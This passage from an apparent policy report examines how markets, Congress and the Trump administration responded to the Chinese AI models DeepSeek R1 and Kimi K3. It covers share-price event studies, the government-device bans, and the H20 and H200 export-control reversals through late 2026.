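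Still, the order of events matters for premise 4, the claim that the kind of signal explains the American reaction. The working R1 model had been public for a week before congressional leaders treated it as an emergency, and by then it had caused a record loss on Wall Street. One would expect this from Yarhi-Milo's work on vivid information. There would have been no crash without R1, but Washington may have been reacting partly to the market losses rather than to Chinese capability.

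### What fell, and by how much

Taboga compares the market's reaction to R1 with its reaction to Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor index) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
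| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |

Each figure runs from the close on the first day to the close on the last. The R1 column covers one trading day because 24 January was a Friday, and the Kimi K3 column covers two.

Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value on 27 January, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* calls the largest one-day loss in stock market history. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) reports that the power companies Vistra and Constellation Energy also fell, by over 28% and 20.8% respectively, and that a fund of uranium and nuclear energy companies lost 11.1%. Apple, however, rose 3.3%.

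This pattern supports Taboga's reading of the episode. The losers were companies that supply data centres, including a Texas electricity company. If investors had mainly feared that DeepSeek would take customers from American AI developers, Meta should have suffered instead. Investors apparently reasoned that if a strong model needed far less computing power, AI companies would buy fewer chips and less electricity than expected.

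### What event studies add

A price change on the day of some news may have other causes. An *event study* tries to remove the part that the rest of the market explains:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

The researcher estimates a share's expected return from how it moved before the event. Suppose a share normally moves 2% when the market moves 1%. If the market falls 1.5% one day, the share's expected return is −3%. If the share actually falls 17%, its abnormal return is the difference, −14%. The *cumulative* abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

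Zhao, a doctoral researcher at Singapore Management University, used this method to test whether a free, downloadable model had made AI users more valuable. The sample was 3,474 US companies, excluding AI developers and their hardware suppliers. Zhao counted a company as exposed to generative AI if its managers or analysts had mentioned the technology on an earnings call in 2023 or 2024, then added up each company's abnormal returns from 21 to 28 January. Exposed companies gained about 1.2% relative to the others, or roughly $200 billion across 733 companies. The AI developers and hardware suppliers, which Zhao analysed separately, had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

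Zhao also ran two checks for false positives. Replacing the AI vocabulary with words about tariffs produced no significant effect, and neither did moving the window to the days before the release. The exposed companies kept their gains over the following month.

The study is marked preliminary. Its window opens on 21 January, the day Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project, which could have raised the returns of companies with AI plans for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek. All the companies experienced the same event in the same week, so their returns were not independent, and 3,474 companies provide much less evidence than 3,474 separate events would. The direction of the result is plausible, but I would put little weight on the exact 1.2%.

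*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* takes a broader approach.

This 2026 study covers 29 dates linked to major AI model releases and sorts US companies by how closely their shares had tracked AI use over the previous 13 weeks. Around the releases, the shares most closely tied to AI use did better on average than those least tied to it. A new model is therefore usually good news for AI-linked shares, so Nvidia's fall in January 2025 is an exception that needs a specific explanation, such as DeepSeek's cost claim.

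The study lists R1 twice, once for its release on 20 January and once for its "market recognition" on 27 January. This describes what happened sensibly, but it weakens the test, because a researcher who picks 27 January because prices moved that day is using the reaction to choose the date. Taboga's window has the same weakness, and he acknowledges that its boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

### A similar fall with different losers

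Like R1, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models when it appeared. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Its price was much less of a shock than R1's. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, compared with $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. o1-preview's tokens had cost about 27 times as much as R1's.

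The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 fell by almost the same amounts for Kimi K3 as they had for R1, but the reaction was immediate. Nvidia lost 4.6%, compared with 17% for R1, and the heaviest losses in Taboga's comparison fell on Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers. Taboga concludes that investors took R1 as news about how much computing AI requires, and Kimi K3 as news that another company could supply a frontier model at roughly the going price. Zhipu and MiniMax sold similar models and had little other business, whereas Alibaba and Tencent had large businesses outside AI.

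Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of a model release. Both windows were during an earnings season, and the July window also overlapped with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Other news could have added to the effect of a release or offset it, so the effect may have been smaller or larger than the measured fall.

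Taboga also has no January 2025 prices for Zhipu or MiniMax, whose shares were not trading then. R1 might have hurt them just as badly if they had been. The difference between Nvidia's two losses is better evidence, because the company appears in both columns and its smaller fall came during a bad week for chip shares generally.

### Why a price fall does not measure a security risk

A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to make, and a small change in expectations can move it a lot. In a standard simplified formula, price equals next year's payout divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth they expect. If they require 10% and expect 7% growth, the gap is 3 percentage points. Lowering expected growth to 6.4% widens the gap to 3.6 points and cuts the price by about 17%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that Nvidia's shares could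 fall as far as they did without investors expecting a disaster for the company.

A loss for Nvidia also need not be a loss for the United States. If Meta had published R1's methods and costs, investors would have had the same reason to expect lower chip sales, with no change in Chinese strength. Zhao's results suggest that many American companies stood to gain from cheaper AI. A secret Chinese advance in military AI could be very dangerous without affecting share prices. If falls in stock indexes measured the threat from China, R1 and Kimi K3 would have been about equally threatening, even though K3 did its worst visible damage to Chinese companies.

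Many analysts thought at the time that the market had overreacted. *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) quotes the investment bank Jefferies calling the fall "largely overdone" and the broker Raymond James predicting that more efficient models could increase demand for computing. Economists call this the *Jevons paradox*, in which using a resource more efficiently can lead people to use more of it in total.

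Chip demand did rise. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, according to Taboga. He also estimates that weekly use of models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted* reports that Nvidia's shares were 60% higher a year after the crash. Even if that gain is measured from the low of 27 January, the shares were about a third above their pre-crash price.

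The recovery shows that the loss did not reliably predict lasting damage, but it doesn't prove that investors were foolish to sell, because they could not have known how quickly AI use would grow. Use of American developers' closed models on OpenRouter also kept growing, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion weekly tokens, although their share of traffic dropped from 64% to 23%.

Taboga argues that customers buy a service that includes software tools, servers, support and a company they can hold to a contract, and that published weights supply only one part of it. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone. Taboga compares this with the 1990s, when free software took business from some companies but increased demand for related products. Price can still lead customers to switch. Taboga also cites Lindy, a start-up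 that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### The "Sputnik moment"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the comparison its best-known form on Sunday 26 January, when he posted that "DeepSeek-R1 is AI's Sputnik moment". *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) reported the post before the US market opened the next morning. Schumer repeated the phrase in the Senate that Monday. In a second speech, within about two days of Andreessen's post, he compared the situation with the space race and said the turning point had come "yesterday" (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*). Andreessen was hardly a neutral observer. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* describes him as a Trump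 ally, and his firm invests in technology companies.

The original Sputnik moment, the Soviet Union's launch of the satellite on 4 October 1957, led to expensive US action within a year. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency to fund military technology. In July President Dwight Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, which opened on 1 October. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which put about $1 billion into education, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and foreign languages. These measures were binding and publicly funded, so they rank well above a speech or an unpassed bill on this report's scale for judging responses.

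Sputnik also offers some support for the wider claim about words and capabilities. In August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and many people in the West doubted it. Less than two months later, a version of the same rocket put Sputnik into orbit, which was far harder to dismiss than the announcement because anyone with a suitable radio could hear the satellite.

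Sputnik and R1 were less alike in other respects. The Soviet government launched Sputnik on a rocket that was direct evidence it could build missiles able to reach the United States, whereas R1 came from a private company and its military value was uncertain. With Sputnik, the Soviet Union had achieved something the United States had not, while DeepSeek had roughly matched a model that OpenAI was already selling. Americans could also download R1 and read a paper on its training, but they could not take Sputnik apart to see how it worked.

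CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* calls R1 a new chapter in an existing race and rejects the comparison to Sputnik. That description fits the US position better. The United States had yet to put anything into orbit when Sputnik launched in 1957, but in January 2025 its companies were already spending heavily on AI, its government had restricted chip sales to China for more than two years, and Trump had announced Stargate before the market reacted to R1.

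## What Congress did

On 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's record loss, the leaders of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) asked the White House to tighten the rules on Chinese AI. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Trump had ordered a review of export controls on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1. The two congressmen wanted the review to consider restricting the H20 and other chips suited to inference.

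They also asked Waltz to consider changing federal purchasing rules so that agencies could not buy AI systems based on Chinese models, except for intelligence and research. Finally, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wanted strict licensing for chip exports to countries through which chips reach China, unless those countries acted against the diversion. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarterly statement, although Nvidia had disclosed that most of these shipments went to users elsewhere.

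The two members rejected the conclusion, which some commentators had already drawn from R1, that export controls did not work. They wrote that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, had himself called the American "embargo on high-end chips" a major obstacle, and that DeepSeek had relied on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the 2022 rule. They thought Washington had updated its controls too slowly.

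DeepSeek gave them a new argument for a policy they already wanted. They said the committee had "long argued" for it, and cited a letter they had sent to the Commerce Department on 2 January, before R1 came out.

Other members disagreed about what had happened and how to respond. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", Bloomberg Government reported that week. The Texas Republican John Cornyn repeated a suggestion that China might be lying, but thought an open model could be "good news" because American companies could build on it. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed the Biden administration's AI policies for holding the United States back. Anyone with enough hardware could have tested the model by then, but some of the people deciding how to respond still doubted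 its abilities.

### Keeping DeepSeek out of government

Some members of Congress wanted to stop a Chinese app from collecting Americans' data, while others wanted to slow China's development of AI. These aims called for different laws. Removing the app from officials' phones protects data but barely affects DeepSeek's research. Chip restrictions might slow that research while leaving the app available.

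Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the best-known bill on data, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (H.R. 1121), on 7 February 2025. U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) lists 16 more cosponsors from both parties. The bill would require the White House budget office to write standards for removing the app from federal agencies' systems, according to The Lobby News' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*.

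Fortune (2025) compared the bill with Congress's earlier ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, on government devices. That precedent makes the bill weak evidence about Chinese AI capabilities. Congress had restricted TikTok without any demonstration that China had caught up in advanced AI, so it might well have responded the same way to a popular but mediocre Chinese chatbot.

On 3 March Gottheimer and LaHood wrote to state governors to ask for similar bans. By the time Wiley Rein published *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Triggers A Wide U.S. Policy Response* (2025), Texas, Virginia and New York had bans, as did NASA, the Navy and the Pentagon.

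Moolenaar proposed a broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act (H.R. 4142), on 25 June 2025, with Krishnamoorthi, LaHood and the New York Democrat Ritchie Torres as cosponsors. U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would give a federal council 60 days to list AI produced by foreign adversaries. Neither bill had left the House Oversight Committee as of the latest entries on the tracker PolicySoup, which date from July 2026 for the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* and September for the *No Adversarial AI Act*.

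The DeepSeek restrictions that did become law were part of the annual defence authorisation act, which members of Congress also use to pass other measures. The act for fiscal year 2026 took effect on 18 December 2025. Its main DeepSeek provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Pentagon 30 days to order the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek, by High-Flyer or by any company that High-Flyer funds or owns at least 20% of. Contractors may not use such AI when working on Pentagon contracts. The defence secretary can grant exceptions for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism.

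For other companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the enacted text of this section requires the secretary only to "consider" issuing guidance on removal. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the section more broadly, as a general ban on AI from those countries.

A separate provision gave the director of national intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing the DeepSeek application from intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

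The Pentagon provision covers the models as well as the app. A contractor who runs a downloaded copy of R1 offline for Pentagon work would break the rule, even though no data would reach China. There may still be reasons to exclude such a copy. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt linked the user to groups such as the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, though it could not establish why. The House Select Committee on the CCP noted this finding in a later letter about Nvidia's help to DeepSeek.

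The law firm Freshfields describes the Pentagon ban as part of a decade-long series of similar measures, the most notable of which is the 2019 defence act's ban on equipment associated with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The ban was a familiar kind of measure for Congress, and it caused little disruption because contractors had plenty of American models to choose from.

### Bills to slow Chinese AI

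The harshest proposal came from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, on the same day as the letter to Waltz. The stated purpose of his bill, S. 321, was to stop Americans from "advancing artificial intelligence capabilities" in China (U.S. Congress, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, 2025). According to PolicySoup's summary, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, the bill would ban Americans from importing Chinese AI technology or exporting their own to China after 180 days, and would outlaw most joint research with Chinese entities of concern. It would also ban Americans from knowingly investing in or lending to such entities if they worked on AI.

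An import ban of this kind would probably cover downloading R1's weights, which Cornyn hoped American companies would do. The ban would have serious drawbacks if it became law, but LegiScan's page for the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* lists Hawley as the only sponsor and shows no action after the bill went to the Judiciary Committee, so the bill is poor evidence that Congress as a whole would accept those drawbacks.

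Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) describes two other bills that were in committee that April. Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican, proposed giving the president power to control exports of important technologies, including AI, to China (H.R. 1122). The FIGHT China Act (H.R. 2246 and S. 1053), from Cornyn and the Kentucky Republican Andy Barr, would let the government block certain American transactions with Chinese companies involving AI models.

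Congress enacted restrictions on American investment in Chinese technologies such as AI, in the same defence act that banned DeepSeek at the Pentagon. These restrictions are the best candidate for a costly congressional response to DeepSeek, because investors give up possible profits. But they were poorly suited to restraining DeepSeek, which was funded by High-Flyer, not American investors. The Treasury had also begun restricting some of these investments on 2 January 2025, before R1 appeared.

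Later bills focused on smuggling. The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) would require makers of advanced chips to add security mechanisms before export, beginning with a way to verify a chip's location. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to put the first requirements in place. Bill Huizenga (R-Michigan) introduced the bill with Bill Foster (D-Illinois) on 15 May 2025, and Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) led the Senate version, S. 1705 (FDD Action, 2026).

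The bill waited ten months before the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. Legis1 gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. DeepSeek may have helped put the bill on the agenda, but the Bloomberg article attributes the bill's new urgency to a criminal case. A week before the vote, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

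The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (S. 1473), from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would pay people who report export violations to BIS. A House committee approved its own version, H.R. 6322, by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed S. 1473 on 20 May 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

The table grades these measures on the response scale, where only step 4 counts as a costly response.

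| Measure | Introduced or enacted | Progress by December 2026 | Step reached | Step if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Waltz | 29 January 2025 | Sent | 2 | – |
| Hawley's decoupling bill, S. 321 | 29 January 2025 | In committee | 2 | 4 |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, H.R. 1121 | 7 February 2025 | In committee | 2 | 3 |
| China Technology Transfer Control Act, H.R. 1122 | February 2025 | No recorded progress beyond committee | 2 | 3 or 4, depending on its use |
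| FIGHT China Act, H.R. 2246 and S. 1053 | March 2025 | Investment limits became law through the defence act | 2 | 4 |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, S. 1473 | 10 April 2025 | Passed the Senate | 2 | 3 |
| Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447 | 15 May 2025 | Through House committee | 2 | 3 or 4, depending on compliance costs |
| No Adversarial AI Act, H.R. 4142 | 25 June 2025 | In committee | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek bans in the defence act | 18 December 2025 | Law | 3 | 3 |
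| Investment limits in the defence act | 18 December 2025 | Law | 4 | 4 |

Premise 2 therefore holds only weakly for Congress. Congress responded to DeepSeek with binding rules that named it, but those rules placed very little burden on the United States. The investment limits were more burdensome, but they were aimed at more than DeepSeek. Congress took about 11 months to enact these measures, roughly as long as it took to pass the National Defense Education Act after Sputnik.

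Congress could still add stronger chip restrictions to the next defence act. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed doing so on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### The hearing and "DeepSeek Unmasked"

A House science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek on 8 April 2025, where two witnesses proposed very different remedies. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, focused on enforcement. He described smuggling deals for H100 chips worth more than $100 million and cited an investigation by *The Information*, which found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines to deceive inspectors.

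Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, recommended open research, more transparency about models and data, and stronger privacy protection. She told members that American models "also ingest all of our data" (Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). A general privacy law would protect Americans from domestic companies too, while a ban on DeepSeek would only move their data to another chatbot.

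Eight days later Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi published "DeepSeek Unmasked", the fullest statement of the case against the company. In it, the House Select Committee on the CCP called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and made four findings, some with much stronger evidence than others.

**Data.** The committee found that the app collects chat histories, device details and typing patterns, and sends them to China. DeepSeek confirms in its privacy policy that it stores data there, and Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the authorities. The security company Feroot also found links in the website's login page to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The committee states as fact in its summary that data flows through this infrastructure, but acknowledges in its detailed discussion that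 the extent of transmission "remains unconfirmed". These concerns apply to DeepSeek's website and app, since someone who runs the downloaded model on their own computer need not send DeepSeek anything.

The House Select Committee on the CCP reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85% of its answers on politically sensitive topics. The figure comes from Promptfoo, a company that tests AI models, which published a set of 1,156 questions that DeepSeek had censored. That implies a test of about 1,360 questions, all on subjects likely to be censored. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee's press release, gives the figure as more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses, without limiting it to political topics. The basic finding is still sound. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and the US government's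 later tests also found political distortion.

The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy American models, relying largely on statements from American AI companies. OpenAI told the committee in writing that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning outputs, and had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI also saw similarities between R1's reasoning and phrasing and those of its own models. According to the committee, DeepSeek staff had bought dozens of accounts under aliases.

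This is more specific than OpenAI's public statement in January. If DeepSeek employees did extract hidden reasoning, OpenAI's decision to conceal o1's full reasoning did less to prevent copying than it appeared to. But OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and the committee kept the letter on file without publishing the underlying records. The committee also called the distillation "unlawful" and "stealing", but the violation it documented was of OpenAI's terms of use, which is a breach of contract rather than theft.

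**Chips.** The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, and the committee used its breakdown:

| Chip | Estimated number | Licence required for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | From October 2022 |
| H100 | 10,000 | From October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | From October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | From April 2025 |

The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted" from export to China. The chips were restricted in April 2025, but half of the estimated total were H20s, which Nvidia could sell freely until that month. DeepSeek or High-Flyer could also have bought the A100s and H800s legally before the rules changed. The 10,000 H100s are the strongest sign of a breach, if the estimate is right. That is a fifth of the number Alexandr Wang suggested in January.

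The committee also said that Singapore authorities had charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The headline of the Reuters article it cites mentions only fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* reports no technical evidence that DeepSeek evaded export controls. The researchers could not confirm that DeepSeek used only 2,048 H800s, but they calculated that its methods could achieve the reported efficiency on that hardware.

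The committee asked Nvidia for customer lists and its communications with DeepSeek. Nvidia replied publicly that it followed the government's directions "to the letter".

The committee built most of its public case on the company's conduct, and none of the four findings concerns how good R1 was. Members were also worried about Chinese progress. In its recommendations, the committee called DeepSeek a warning that China could still innovate quickly "despite U.S. efforts to stop them". It also quoted an unnamed American AI executive who put the US lead at about three months, not 18.

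### What became of the recommendations

The committee wanted broader export controls with better enforcement, and preparation for surprise advances in AI. These were its main proposals and their results:

| Recommendation | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restrict the H20 and similar chips | Commerce imposed a licence rule that April and later eased it |
| Keep Chinese models out of federal purchasing and devices | Partly law, for DeepSeek at the Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
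| Reward people who report export violations | Passed the Senate |
| Require location checks for chips at risk of diversion | A related bill passed a House committee |
| Control remote access to American chips and tighten limits on chip-making equipment | In bills that leaders planned to attach to the next defence act |
| Write security standards against theft and distillation of American models | Partly law, through security guidance from the National Security Agency |
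| Monitor China's progress towards artificial general intelligence | Partly law, through a new Pentagon committee |

The last two results come from the 2026 defence act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes an order for the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. The act also requires a Pentagon committee to assess how close rivals are to artificial general intelligence and report to Congress by the beginning of 2027, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The select committee had suggested that the Commerce Department do the monitoring.

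"DeepSeek Unmasked" did not necessarily cause the measures that match its recommendations. For example, the Senate already had Rounds and Warner's bill to reward whistleblowers six days before the committee published its recommendation.

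## What the executive branch did

The Commerce Department can restrict a chip by writing to the company that makes it, so the Trump administration could act much faster than Congress. But its first response to DeepSeek was only a statement on 27 January 2025, in which Trump made his "wake-up call" remark and urged American industries to concentrate on winning. Meyer reported the next day that Trump also welcomed DeepSeek's low costs, calling them "good because you don't have to spend as much money". That view is reasonable for a country with many companies that want to buy AI, and Zhao's share price results suggest that investors in those companies agreed.

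David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed the AI race would be "very competitive" and that the United States could not be complacent. He also took it as proof that Trump had been right to rescind President Joe Biden's AI safety order, which he believed had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 could not have been his reason. Like Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi in Congress, Sacks used DeepSeek to support a policy he already favoured.

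On the same Monday, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. Robert Trager, a political scientist, told Meyer that the threat was "in clear tension" with the administration's plans for AI, because the tariffs would make new American data centres much more expensive. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, expected national security officials to be less pleased about DeepSeek than Trump was.

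### Bans on government devices

At least one part of the military had already objected. The Navy warned staff off DeepSeek on Friday 24 January, before the market fell. Other agencies followed, according to reports by CNBC, Bloomberg and Reuters at the time:

| Agency | Date in 2025 | Action | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 24 January | Told personnel not to use DeepSeek for work or personal tasks | Security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use |
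| Pentagon | 28 January | Began blocking access on its networks | Security, after staff had connected work computers to DeepSeek's servers |
| NASA | 31 January | Barred DeepSeek from its data, devices and networks | Privacy and national security, because the servers are outside the United States |
| Commerce Department | By mid-March | Prohibited DeepSeek on government equipment | Protection of the department's information systems |

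The Navy's email is slight evidence against the idea that federal officials overlooked R1 until investors panicked. But the Navy and the other agencies treated DeepSeek as an untrustworthy online service, and none of them cited the model's ability as a reason for acting.

These bans were binding but cost the government almost nothing, so they belong at step 3 of the response scale. They also did not apply to private users. American companies could still use Chinese open-weight models in October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

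### The H20: blocked in April, approved in July

The administration's most expensive measure restricted sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy the 2023 limits. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and on 14 April it told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed, its speed of exchanging data with other chips, or a combination of the two.

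Nvidia disclosed all this to investors on 15 April. According to its filing, the government was concerned that buyers in China might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. The filing did not mention DeepSeek, although the leaders of the House select committee had asked for an H20 restriction in January, with DeepSeek as their main example. The H20 is well suited to reasoning models such as R1, which need a lot of computing for inference because they write long answers.

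The chip restriction was clearly a step 4 measure. Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 chips it could no longer sell and for supplies it had agreed to buy. The final charge was $4.5 billion because the company was able to reuse some materials. Nvidia also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s before its quarter ended on 27 April, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. The charge and the lost sales partly count the same chips, so adding them together would overstate the loss. The lost sales alone, $10.5 billion over two quarters, are more than double the $4.2 billion of chip-making equipment that the United States exported directly to China in all of 2024. Nvidia's smaller rival AMD warned of a charge of up to $800 million on a comparable chip.

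The effective ban on H20 sales lasted three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the chip. BIS had never banned the H20 outright, so it only had to start approving licence applications, not repeal a rule.

Officials gave several reasons for the change. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, connected it to a trade agreement under which China would resume supplying rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and defence companies need. He also described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the restriction had been a "negotiating chip" in that spring's talks with China.

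In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20%. The arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At the end of the month, Nvidia said the government had not yet published a rule to put the arrangement into effect.

Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Beijing was therefore largely responsible for Nvidia's lost Chinese sales from August onwards, so they shouldn't count as a sacrifice Washington chose to make.

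### The stronger H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The decision came after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On the performance measure in BIS's rules, the H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score of about 2,400. Eight months earlier, the administration had blocked the H20 as too dangerous to sell without a licence.

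The administration kept its ban on Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and stronger generation of chips. The H200 belongs to the previous generation, Hopper, as do the H100, H800 and H20.

BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. Until then it had generally presumed that it would refuse licences for a chip as strong as the H200. Now it would consider each application separately, subject to several conditions:

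- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before shipment.
- The exporter had to certify that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips.
- The buyer needed security procedures to keep unauthorised users out.
- The total computing performance shipped to China could not exceed half of what the company had sold to American customers for the same product.

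The government's share rose to 25%, collected as an import tariff. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, and chips bound for China would enter the United States first, where the government could tax them. This avoided the constitutional problem with taxing exports.

David Feith, a former Trump administration official and critic of chip sales to China, called these licensing rules "relatively restrictive" in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). Still, the rules relaxed an existing control, and their conditions only limited how far the administration was opening the market. They are therefore poor evidence that the administration made sacrifices to respond to Chinese progress.

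### What has reached China

Deliveries were slow. China had received no H200s as of April 2026, according to Feith. In July the United States was licensing more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. The American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

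Sales then rose sharply and stopped again. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left the products out of its forecast for the next quarter, Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). The company's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics" were changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

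Beijing appears to have been the main obstacle to imports of the H200 chip. AsiaOne reported that the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but that China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, while around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

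These figures are hard to reconcile. At the illustrative price of $30,000 a chip used earlier for DeepSeek's cluster, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each. But 600,000 chips would cost about $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as Chinese sales, or the estimate is too high.

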